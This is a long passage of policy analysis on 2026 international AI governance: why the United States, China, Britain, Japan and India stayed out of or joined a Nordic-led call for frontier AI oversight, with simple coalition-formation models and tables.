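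The shipping example is the best evidence for Trump's view. Governments set up a technical agency to agree on rules for ships, and decades later its members were considering a charge that Trump said would raise shipping costs by 10 to 20 percent. If he expects AI standards to expand in the same way, he has good reason to object before the new institution is created.

Founding members can limit an institution's powers in its charter and require every member's consent to extend them. The United States also can't stop others from founding one. If it stays out, American companies that sell abroad may have to follow standards their government didn't help write. Axios also raised the possibility that the country could be absent from any agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

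All these replies assume that there is a serious danger to prevent, which Trump denies. He told the General Assembly that the people who warn about AI are "the same people" who warned about global warming. Kratsios had earlier called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Trump's comparison fails because climate change is real. He is also wrong about who is worried, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for safeguards the next day. The UN had just published a scientific report that found a slight but real potential for catastrophic, irreversible harm, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Even so, a president who thinks the danger is imaginary won't accept an international institution to deal with it, however carefully its founders limit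 its powers.

### What the United States will still join

American officials still cooperate on AI when they don't have to accept an outside authority. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described the White House as highly sceptical of global frameworks but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. The administration was still talking to allies about responding to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A White House adviser also spoke at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, mainly about growth and putting AI to use.

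In November, the United States signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the AI supply chain with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It covers chips, software, know-how, ports and energy supplies, according to *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik on the State Department's announcement. The signatories will set up joint working groups on AI use, supply chains and security, so the US administration will even accept some standing bodies when it leads the group.

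The United States probably objects not only to international institutions but also to strict rules on AI developers, including rules that national governments write for themselves. The Paris Call of November 2026 is partial evidence of this. It proposed no new institution and left each country's authorities to set or recognise the safety standards. That should have suited a government that wants AI governance to be local, but the United States still didn't sign. Stan cites the technology journalist Lance Ulanoff, who similarly concluded from Trump's UN speech that Trump doesn't want AI regulated at home or abroad.

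That is slightly too simple, because Trump is happy to use the Justice Department to threaten companies himself. A president can decide case by case when to use prosecutors, but a published standard would apply to every company and limit the president's discretion. This may be partly why he prefers using prosecutors, although he hasn't said so.

### China's case for a UN institution

China's foreign ministry took the opposite position in October 2023, when it supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI" in its Global AI Governance Initiative. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this passage in a collection of Chinese statements published by MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Three years later, the September Call's signatories made a very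 similar request, asking UN members to "explore creating" an international institution.

Chinese officials have kept to this line. On 15 September 2026, six days before the Call, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all countries should build a global framework on "broad-based consensus", according to Xinhua. China had published the third version of its AI safety framework the day before. At the Security Council the following week, China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

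China has good strategic reasons to prefer the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, and most members of the General Assembly are developing countries, many of which support Chinese positions on technology. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence, especially as the United States withdraws from international bodies. These selfish reasons don't show that the proposal is bad or that China would ignore the rules.

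A better reason to be cautious about the Chinese offer is that, as long as the United States refuses to join a global institution, China can support one without expecting to face its inspectors. "Discussions" about an institution commit China to almost nothing, and China's 2023 wording leaves unclear whether the body could examine a company's models. Chinese diplomats would give much stronger evidence of their intentions if they proposed specific powers for the institution, such as access to models before release, and accepted that these would apply in China too.

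The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to set up in July 2026, gives some idea of what kind of international body China builds when it can act freely. President Xi Jinping had promoted it at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. Roytburg notes that no major Western democracy was among the 29, and that China presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

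The organisation's 29 member countries are about 15% of the UN's 193 members, which is hard to reconcile with Guo's standard of broad consensus. The twenty countries that first signed the September Call are about 10%, so Chinese officials can hardly object to the Call on the grounds that its group was small.

They might object to who was in the group. Since 2025, China has shown more interest in evaluating models than its record of signing joint calls suggests. In Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. A network of Chinese institutes, CnAISDA, represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this network as a sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN,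 but found that the network didn't appear set up to test frontier models itself.

This evidence weakens the idea that China rejects outside evaluation altogether, but only slightly, because sharing methods is much easier than letting a foreign evaluator examine an unreleased Chinese model. It is consistent with a government that is more comfortable with evaluation when its own institutes help design the tests.

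### Why the drafters matter

Beijing appears to have given no public reason for not signing the September Call, although Chinese officials spoke about AI governance repeatedly between September and November 2026. It isn't clear whether Norway and Finland contacted China before the launch. Any explanation of China's absence is therefore an inference from what its government has said and done elsewhere.

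The Call's main concern, AI systems that get around safeguards and act without permission, should have been acceptable, since six days earlier Guo had said that countries must keep AI from "getting out of control". But a government can share that concern and still dislike the consequences of signing, because the Call leaves many important choices for later. It asks for evaluation by "qualified" people and for meetings when AI passes certain thresholds, but it does not define "frontier AI", settle who qualifies, or name any thresholds.

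The governments that wrote the first text will have an advantage in filling in these details. Suppose the sponsors later define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and accept evaluators from the American, British and European institutes that already do this work. Chinese companies would then send their best models to foreign evaluators, under a threshold Chinese officials had no part in choosing. China could argue for different choices after signing, but it would be asking the others to change their plan. If it helped write the text, it could insist on Chinese evaluators from the start.

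Signing also affects a country's standing. China presents itself as a leader in AI governance, and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, has promoted a "Global Governance Initiative" that Xi launched in September 2025. If China had signed below twenty smaller AI powers, it would have appeared to follow a plan it had partly proposed itself, and the sponsors would have received the credit.

Chinese officials have complained about exclusive groups for some time. After Vance warned about authoritarian regimes in February 2025, the foreign ministry said it opposed drawing lines based on ideology, as Global Times reported in *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025). In June 2026, the ministry said AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers, according to Zhao's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (2026).

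The clearest statement came in November, when a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the American declaration with nine partners. She said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles" (Yicai, 2026, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*; translated from the Chinese). Her answer is evidence of how Beijing reacts to a text that other governments have written without it. But the American declaration was about protecting supply chains, partly from China, and no one had offered China a place in it, whereas the September Call was open to any leader.

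The Call's signatories were also less Western than this complaint suggests. Thirteen of the original twenty countries are Western, counting Canada and Australia, but the rest include Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. However, six of the twenty also took part in American-led supply chain efforts in 2026. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the November declaration. A Chinese official could see on the list many of the governments that work with the United States to keep technology secure from China.

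Two facts suggest that China's absence was not purely anti-Western. China had signed texts with Western sponsors before, including the British-led Bletchley Declaration and the French and Indian statement in Paris. It also had fairly good relations with the sponsors of the Call. When Wang visited Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway in early July 2026, China and the four countries agreed to strengthen their dialogue on AI governance and protect the role of the UN, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026).

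Eleven weeks later, two of the four Nordic governments launched a call that they had prepared in one week. Chinese diplomats may have felt that the dialogue they had just agreed to mattered little if they weren't consulted about the call. If China was consulted and declined, it probably objected to something in the text. Norway or Finland could clarify whether China was consulted by publishing the list of governments they phoned.

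### Export controls as a grievance

China's complaint about small circles is closely tied to US export controls on chips. American companies need a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and the US government can refuse to grant one. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The United States says the controls are for national security, but Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep China short of computing power, with safety and security as the excuse.

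In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published rules that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said AI must not become a game for the rich, according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before they took effect, but kept strict limits on sales to China. Because the Biden rules covered so many countries, China could present its grievance as one much of the world shared.

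The dispute has since spread from chips to models. In July 2026, American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for copying American models by training on their answers. China's commerce ministry called this a typical form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September, Mao rejected a similar accusation from American intelligence agencies and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

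China's grievance over chip export controls could keep it out of a joint call. Chinese leaders might withhold cooperation on safety so they can trade it for chips, since looser controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington that month. They might also distrust any safety proposal from governments that help enforce the controls. The Netherlands, for example, signed the September Call and restricts sales of Dutch chipmaking machines to China.

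China's grievance over U.S. chip controls doesn't by itself explain why it stays out of some calls for oversight. The United States tightened the controls in October 2023, about two weeks before both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. China also signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, while the controls were still in force. If Chinese leaders were refusing to cooperate on safety because of the controls, they would probably have refused to sign those declarations too. More likely, the controls make China suspicious of calls that include strict checks, because it expects its rivals to influence how evaluators carry them out.

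### The fear that safety rules will deny technology

Pakistan raised a similar worry for countries without frontier companies when it warned the Security Council about safety measures that deny technology. Roytburg read the warning as a reference to American chip controls, or to rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of China's new organisation, so its view doesn't represent every developing country's. But the worry could come true in several ways.

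Regulators who limit computing power might require a licence for large chip purchases, and countries without trusted inspectors might not get one. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would take away the versions that people can run for free. Exporters could also restrict access directly. In June 2026, G7 governments debated a plan to offer American AI systems only to countries they considered trustworthy, according to Quartz (2026), and the Trump administration had recently put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models. Officials in poorer countries can therefore easily see how a safety standard could become a condition for access.

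The issue matters greatly to these countries because they have so little AI capacity of their own. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in a consultation before its dialogue in Geneva. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

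A rough calculation shows how easily the harm of losing access to AI could outweigh the safety benefit for a country like Pakistan. In the earlier example, testing one model saved the world $2 billion on average by making a $1 trillion accident less likely. Pakistan has about 0.35% of the world economy, so its share would be about $7 million, or less than 3 cents per person. A rule against open models that brought the same benefit would leave Pakistan worse off if it cost Pakistanis 3 cents each. If the possible accident were ten times as bad, the rule would still leave Pakistan worse off at any cost above about 28 cents each. The result depends on assumptions nobody can check, but it explains why a poor country could reasonably support tests in general and still oppose rules that make AI more expensive or harder to get.

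The September Call partly anticipated this objection by asking for trusted evaluation in every region, and the leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed it. But many poorer governments want access to chips or models, which is much more than access to an evaluator. A sponsor could answer the objection more fully by adding a promise that passing a safety test would entitle a country to buy the technology. The United States would have trouble accepting that promise while it wants to decide for itself who can buy American chips.

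American officials do offer access, but on different terms. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share in AI's benefits (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). A country that isn't sure it will always be an ally may prefer an international rule, or a free Chinese model that no one can take back.

### Whether China shares Trump's position

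On 24 September 2026, hours before he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." He didn't explain what he meant, but he went on to say that his guardrail was the Justice Department, so he was probably rejecting new rules.

Standing next to Trump later that day, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". He didn't ask for a treaty or inspections, and someone who wanted no new rules could have said the same thing, so his words alone don't prove Trump wrong. But they suggest a different emphasis, since Xi spoke of managing AI as a duty the two governments share, while Trump spoke of his own prosecutors.

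Other Chinese statements contradict Trump more directly. Guo had called for stronger safeguards and a global framework nine days earlier. On 23 October, Wang said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A government that wanted to leave everything as it was would not need global rules. Xi may have told Trump something different in private, but on the public evidence, Trump's claim about China's position on international rules is false.

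His claim is more accurate about what the two governments do. Neither has agreed to let foreign evaluators examine its companies' unreleased models, and since Trump returned to office, neither has signed a joint call for independent evaluation. If Norway and Finland asked both governments to open their companies to outside tests, both might well refuse. Trump would object to the outside authority. Xi has been asking for one at the UN for three years, so he would have to explain why this one was wrong.

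## Why other AI states hold back or join late

Stanciuc reported that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the September Call the day after its launch. None of them has rejected international oversight of AI the way Trump has, and three of the four are close American allies, so China's complaint about exclusive groups doesn't fit them either. A government might instead stay out because it wants to keep good relations with Washington, save its influence for its own initiative, or protect a young AI industry, or because it finds the text too weak or vague.

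Britain, France, Japan and India all endorsed outside evaluation in Seoul in May 2024, so a general dislike of it is unlikely to explain why they held back or joined late. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published by the UK government, lists them as signatories along with Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In Seoul, however, they signed alongside the United States. France joined the September Call within days without the United States, but Britain, Japan and India were still missing on 24 September, and none of the three appears to have joined since.

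### Britain's refusal in Paris

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, fifteen months after it hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley. A government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

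The description was fair, since the Paris statement called for a dialogue on AI governance but included no outside checks on developers. It is less clear why this was a reason to refuse to sign, because a vague statement commits its signatories to very little. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to tell what the British government disagreed with in the text. A government can sometimes get a stronger text by refusing a weak one, but only if it tells the hosts what would change its mind. British officials don't seem to have said publicly what wording they wanted.

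Some evidence suggests that Britain's concern about security was sincere. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. But the new name may also have pleased an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, so the change doesn't prove the concern was sincere.

Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, which also refused to sign that day. Downing Street denied it, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". But the timing made the suspicion reasonable. Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that week, and the BBC reported that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with his administration. Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, met Trump in Washington sixteen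 days later. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

UKAI also had doubts about the statement's environmental goals, given how much energy the industry needs. The UK government probably didn't share those doubts, because it signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit.

A year after the Paris summit, Starmer's government signed the New Delhi declaration, which was even vaguer about governance and didn't mention frontier AI or testing before release. If vagueness was enough to keep Britain out in Paris, it should have kept Britain out in New Delhi too. One obvious difference is that the United States signed in New Delhi but not in Paris. Britain may have had other reasons to sign in New Delhi, such as its relations with India, with which it had agreed a trade deal in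 2025. Even so, the official reasons for not signing in Paris look incomplete, and a wish to avoid a quarrel with Trump probably influenced that decision.

### Burnham's alternative to the September Call

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, had another reason to hold back, because he was planning his own initiative. On the eve of the UN General Assembly he told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" on AI and would seek a global agreement when it led the G20 in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported that he was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister. Burnham said he would reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach to AI. The meeting was due on 22 September, the day after Norway and Finland launched their Call.

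British critics thought the government should have signed anyway. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". He said the government would want to stay "in lock step" with the United States, partly because Britain had special access to American models through the AI Security Institute, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Jones had left the government by then, so this was an informed inference rather than an official explanation. The government has apparently never said why it didn't sign.

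The access Jones described is valuable because it lets the institute test some American models before their release, which hardly any other foreign government can do. But the companies provide this access, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN for shared rules that same week, so they would have had little reason to punish Britain for a similar request. The American government might have reacted differently, by pressing the companies to give Britain less access or by sharing less intelligence itself.

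British officials also don't seem to have been very afraid of losing access. They had told AI companies that they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate if they didn't get it. Burnham probably wasn't mainly trying to avoid annoying Trump either, since he used his speech to the General Assembly to call for "a single set of global principles and standards" hours after Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

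His G20 plan explains more. A government that wants to broker an agreement between the United States, China and everyone else may not want to sign a text that neither country supports, because the two might then see that government as a party to the dispute. Suppose a G20 agreement including both countries would be worth 100 times as much to Britain as signing the September Call. Britain would then do better to stay out if signing would reduce the chance of a G20 agreement by more than one percentage point.

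Burnham might not have met even that low bar. Trump already knew from the speech that Britain wanted global standards, so he would have learned little from a signature. And if his opposition had already cut the chance of a meaningful G20 agreement to below 1%, signing couldn't have reduced it by more than one percentage point. The strategy makes sense only if Burnham had a real chance of persuading Trump and signing would have damaged it.

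The Call did not require Britain to give up its own plan. The text published by the President of Finland welcomes "recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies, and Burnham told the General Assembly that his G20 plan would bring together initiatives such as Norway's. Jones suggested that Britain sign the Call and then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply it.

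Burnham himself later weakened the case for waiting. By 30 November he was saying the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too late to address the risks, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A cyberattack, apparently aided by AI, had recently forced Britain's welfare department to take some services offline. The government still promoted its own agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks on developers and prompt incident reports, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain therefore accepts much of what the September Call asks for.

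Unlike the British announcement, the Call proposes that UN members explore creating a new international institution. Britain had already complained in 2025 about a lack of clarity on global governance, and the Call gives very little detail about how the institution would work. British officials could reasonably have objected to that part of the text, though they don't seem to have done so in public.

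The government was also struggling to agree on how far AI rules at home should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A parliamentary committee had called in Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss, among other things, whether the law should require independent tests before release. If Burnham had signed a call for mandatory testing in September, its members would have asked him when Britain planned to require it.

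Narayan's argument against a bill makes it harder to believe that Britain was protecting its own frontier developers. He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law, because developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners but are not banned from training. Even so, a minister who thinks nobody can lawfully build these models in Britain has little reason to fear that testing them would hurt British companies.

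### How closely Britain follows the United States

The United States has declined to support five international decisions on AI since January 2025. Britain declined to support two of them, the Paris statement and the September Call. But it signed the A Coruña text on military AI and the Paris Call, which the United States did not, and it didn't join the United States in voting against the members of the UN's scientific panel. India matched the United States on three of the five, and nobody suggests that India takes its AI policy from Washington. So a few matching refusals are weak evidence that one country is following another.

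Both British refusals came shortly before a prime minister met Trump. The timing fits a government that avoids disagreements at sensitive moments but is otherwise willing to differ, although two cases aren't enough to establish a pattern. Timing also can't explain why Britain appears not to have endorsed the September Call after the meeting, when the Call was still open.

The G20 plan could explain that, but the plan still depends on Washington. The G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States can block any agreement Burnham proposes. The United States also hosts the group's next summit, in Miami, before Britain takes over. Britain would therefore be saving its influence partly for negotiations with Trump. Downing Street can truthfully say that Britain is pursuing its own policy, even if that policy needs American consent.

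### France's late signature

France signed the September Call a few days after its launch, and the government doesn't seem to have explained the delay. President Emmanuel Macron's speech to the General Assembly on 22 September gives some idea of his priorities. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), he said every region should develop its own computing power and language models. He wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". He also said France intended to take part in the race to build frontier AI.

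France has its own AI developer to protect, Mistral, which would find the cost of tests harder to bear than its larger American rivals would. Rules for frontier AI can affect a country's plans even if none of its companies builds frontier models yet. French officials have worried about this before, and in November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in asking the EU to govern the general-purpose models behind many AI products through codes of conduct, while other governments wanted binding rules. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were among the developers that stood to benefit.

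By 2026 this concern was not strong enough to keep France or Germany out of the September Call. The EU had adopted its binding AI Act despite their objections, and the Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. French and German companies had to follow those rules whether or not their national leaders signed the Call. International standards might help these companies by making competitors elsewhere do similar work.

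Macron's plan for independence also gives him a reason to support oversight. France will use many American and Chinese models for years, however well Mistral does, and French officials would learn more about them from an outside evaluation. The delay of a few days could reflect a busy week of diplomacy. It is too short to be good evidence that Macron was protecting Mistral, whose position didn't change between 21 and 24 September.

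France supported Norway's initiative and still launched its own Paris Call seven weeks later, which weakens the argument that Britain had to choose. But France wasn't offering to be a neutral broker between the United States and China, so it had less to lose by joining a text without them.

### Japan, India and other absences

Neither Japan nor India appears to have given a public reason for staying out of the September Call, but their official AI policies show which explanations are plausible.

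Japan has supported independent testing for years. When it led the G7 in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code asking developers of advanced AI to use independent external testing, among other measures. Its 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use and sets no fines for companies that ignore government advice. The government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in, so it could support outside testing and still hesitate to call for making it mandatory.

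But Japan did sign the Paris Call in November, perhaps because that text let it keep control of its own safety standards. The Paris Call also doesn't propose a new institution, and it is friendlier to industry. Its signatories describe responsible development and reliable AI systems as "unprecedented drivers" of progress, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

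Japan's choices, like Britain's, are therefore consistent with an objection to the institution proposed in the September Call. They are also consistent with the simpler explanation that Japanese officials may not have had time to consider a text its sponsors prepared in a week. Loyalty to the United States is a poor explanation, because Japan signed both the Paris Call and the A Coruña text without the United States.

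India signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call. A wish to protect its young industry is a better explanation than an objection to the institution, which can't account for both choices. The Indian government pays for computing power and supports start-ups building Indian language models. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 say that innovation should come before cautionary restraint, other things being equal, and that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now. The New Delhi declaration took a similar position three months later.

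These were India's own policies, and the government hasn't publicly linked them to its absence from either call. India signed the Seoul statement in 2024, when its industry was even younger, but that statement didn't ask for mandatory evaluations, so signing it is compatible with staying out of the two calls. The September Call responds to a common Indian concern by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" between countries in access to AI's benefits.

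Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, wasn't among the first signatories of the September Call. In New York that week he said that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission", so he evidently didn't oppose oversight. He also complained that a few companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, and he may have preferred to work through the UN. South Korea, which had hosted the 2024 summit, wasn't on the list either. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, spent his speech on the unequal distribution of AI's benefits and announced a global AI hub in his own country. Neither leader is known to have explained his absence from the list.

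### Why similar states signed

Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined the September Call even though they rely heavily on American technology. This suggests that dependence on the United States is not what kept other countries out. The table compares these four with the four countries that were missing at first. The entries on industry come from general knowledge of each country's developers, and the column on initiatives covers only international texts or plans that a government led in 2026.

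| Country | What it could lose in Washington | Its own AI developers | Its own initiative in 2026 | September Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Access to unreleased models, security ties | Google DeepMind, American-owned | G20 plan | No |
| France | Security ties | Mistral | Paris Call | Yes, late |
| Japan | Military protection | Several smaller companies | None prominent | No |
| India | Trade and access to chips | State-supported start-ups | New Delhi declaration | No |
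| Canada | Its largest export market | Cohere | None prominent | Yes |
| Germany | Military protection | Several smaller companies | None prominent | Yes |
| Singapore | Access to chips and cloud services | Models for regional languages | None prominent | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Licences for advanced chips | State-funded Falcon models | None prominent | Yes |

Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so it has more to fear from angering an American president than Britain does. But its relations with Trump were already poor after disputes about tariffs and his talk of making Canada an American state, so Mark Carney had little goodwill to protect. Burnham, by contrast, was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister.

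This explanation fits the Emirates less well. They signed even though they had good relations with Trump and needed American approval to buy the best chips for an enormous data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Their foreign minister signed for them, while most other countries' signatories were presidents or prime ministers. He may have signed to make the endorsement less conspicuous, or because he was in New York.

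The United States doesn't seem to have punished governments for backing the September Call. In November, two months after signing, the Emirates and Singapore joined the American declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. Norway, which sponsored the Call, also belongs to Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. British officials couldn't have known in September how Washington would react, but by November signing had done little visible harm.

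The wish to protect a young industry also doesn't explain why some countries signed and others didn't. The Emirates have spent heavily on their own models, and Canada has Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, yet both countries signed. They may have expected the rules to apply only to larger American and Chinese developers, or thought that testing would make customers trust their products. India's leaders could have reasoned the same way, so a young industry alone can't be enough to keep a country out.

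The table gives only weak evidence that countries held back because they were leading their own initiatives. Of the three that led one in 2026, only France signed, while four of the five others did. If the five signatures had fallen at random among the eight countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would have appeared about 29% of the time (16 of 56 arrangements). India had also finished its declaration seven months before the September Call, so it no longer had a text to save its influence for. If India is counted in the other group, one of two countries with an initiative signed and four of six without one did, which is hardly a difference. The G20 plan is still the best explanation for Britain's choice because of what Burnham said about the plan, but it doesn't explain why the other countries made different choices.

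The Call gives the same reasons for every signatory, so it doesn't show why each of these four governments joined. Personal contact may have mattered. Carney replied to Støre in ten minutes, which left officials little time to work out the effect on Canadian industry or on relations with Trump.

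## What a coalition can achieve without the leading AI states

Twenty countries and the European Commission backed the September Call at its launch, without the United States or China. Economists have studied free riding in environmental treaties, where some countries pay to cut pollution and others enjoy the cleaner air for nothing. The same can happen with AI if one country's precautions make every country safer.

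### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two mathematical models to study such treaties, and in both, they achieve little when many countries are involved.

In a simple model, a state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of *b*. Assume *b* is less than *c*, so no state restrains itself alone. If all *k* members of a coalition restrain themselves, each gets *kb* − *c*, so they at least break even only if *kb* ≥ *c*.

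Suppose there are ten states. Each coalition member that acts gives every state a benefit of *b* = 1, but acting reduces that member's own payoff by *c* = 3.5. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so a coalition of three does nothing. Four members would each get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The six outsiders would each get 4, because they receive the same benefit without the reduction.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
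|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (does not act) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders | 65 |

A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it gets 4 by staying out. None of the original four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. In a coalition of five or more, a member can leave knowing that the rest will keep acting. Four is therefore the only size at which an active coalition is stable, and such a coalition produces 40% of what the world would gain if every state took part.

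A coalition achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when there is more to gain. If each state gives up only 1.5 through restraint, two states are enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable coalition has two members and the world gains 17 out of a possible 85. If each state gives up 8.5, nine states join, but even full cooperation would be worth only 15.

Real governments sometimes do better than the theory predicts. Osmani and Tol point out that it can't explain agreements with very high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The simple model omits, among other things, rewards that only members receive, such as easier trade. If the reward is worth *m*, a fifth state joins when 1.5 + *m* is at least 4, so *m* must be at least 2.5. This minimum equals what the state loses by its own restraint minus what it gains from it (*c* − *b*), and it is the same for every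 later state.

The September Call's long list of signatories is consistent with the theory. A state will act without any coalition if it gains more than it gives up, and testing would require most of the signatories to give up almost nothing. The list is therefore weak evidence that these governments would accept a real sacrifice.

### When two states have most of the computing power

States differ widely in AI computing power, whereas the ten in the example all matter equally. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for everyone else. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which cites Epoch AI's figures. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models. It has only three of the 60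 largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

Suppose each state's restraint now matters in proportion to its computing power. Full restraint by all ten still gives every state a benefit of 10, of which American restraint provides 7.2, Chinese restraint 1, and restraint by each of the other eight states 0.225. If what a state gives up by restraining itself is also proportional to its computing power, the United States gives up 25.2, China 3.5 and each of the others about 0.79.

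If the other eight acted, they would remove 18% of the risk. But each would again do better by leaving, and the stable coalition again has four members (4 × 0.225 = 0.9, just above the cost of 0.79). Those four remove only 9% of the risk. The United States stays out even if everyone else joins, because its cost would be 25.2 and its benefit only 10. If it received a quarter of the world's benefit, in line with its share of the world economy, its benefit would be 25 and it would roughly break even.

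Computing power is only a rough guide to risk. The signatories host very few frontier developers, so restraint at home might remove even less than 9% of the risk. But most AI users live outside the United States and China, so other governments have more influence over how companies sell and use models than over how they build them.

Economists have drawn a similar lesson about the climate. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help, but that splitting UN negotiations into smaller groups doesn't. The September Call began with about twenty countries, but without the two leading AI states, which are the equivalent of the largest emitters.

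### The signatories' leverage

The signatories have some power over companies in other countries, mainly because those companies want to sell to them or buy from them. The model leaves this out. In the model, a state can restrain only itself.

| Source of leverage | Legal power | Reach over American companies | Reach over Chinese companies | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU market rules | Model access, fines, recall | Strong for models sold in the EU | Strong for online services, weak for downloaded models | American tariffs or limits on access to models |
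| Dutch chip-making machines | Export licences | Indirect, through chip factories | Strong, but largely used already | Chinese limits on exports; American pressure |
| Joint testing institutes | Usually none | Needs the company's consent | Open-weight models, after release | Loss of early access |
| Shared incident reports | A reporting duty in the EU, mostly voluntary elsewhere | Good for incidents that affect Europe | Weaker | Little |

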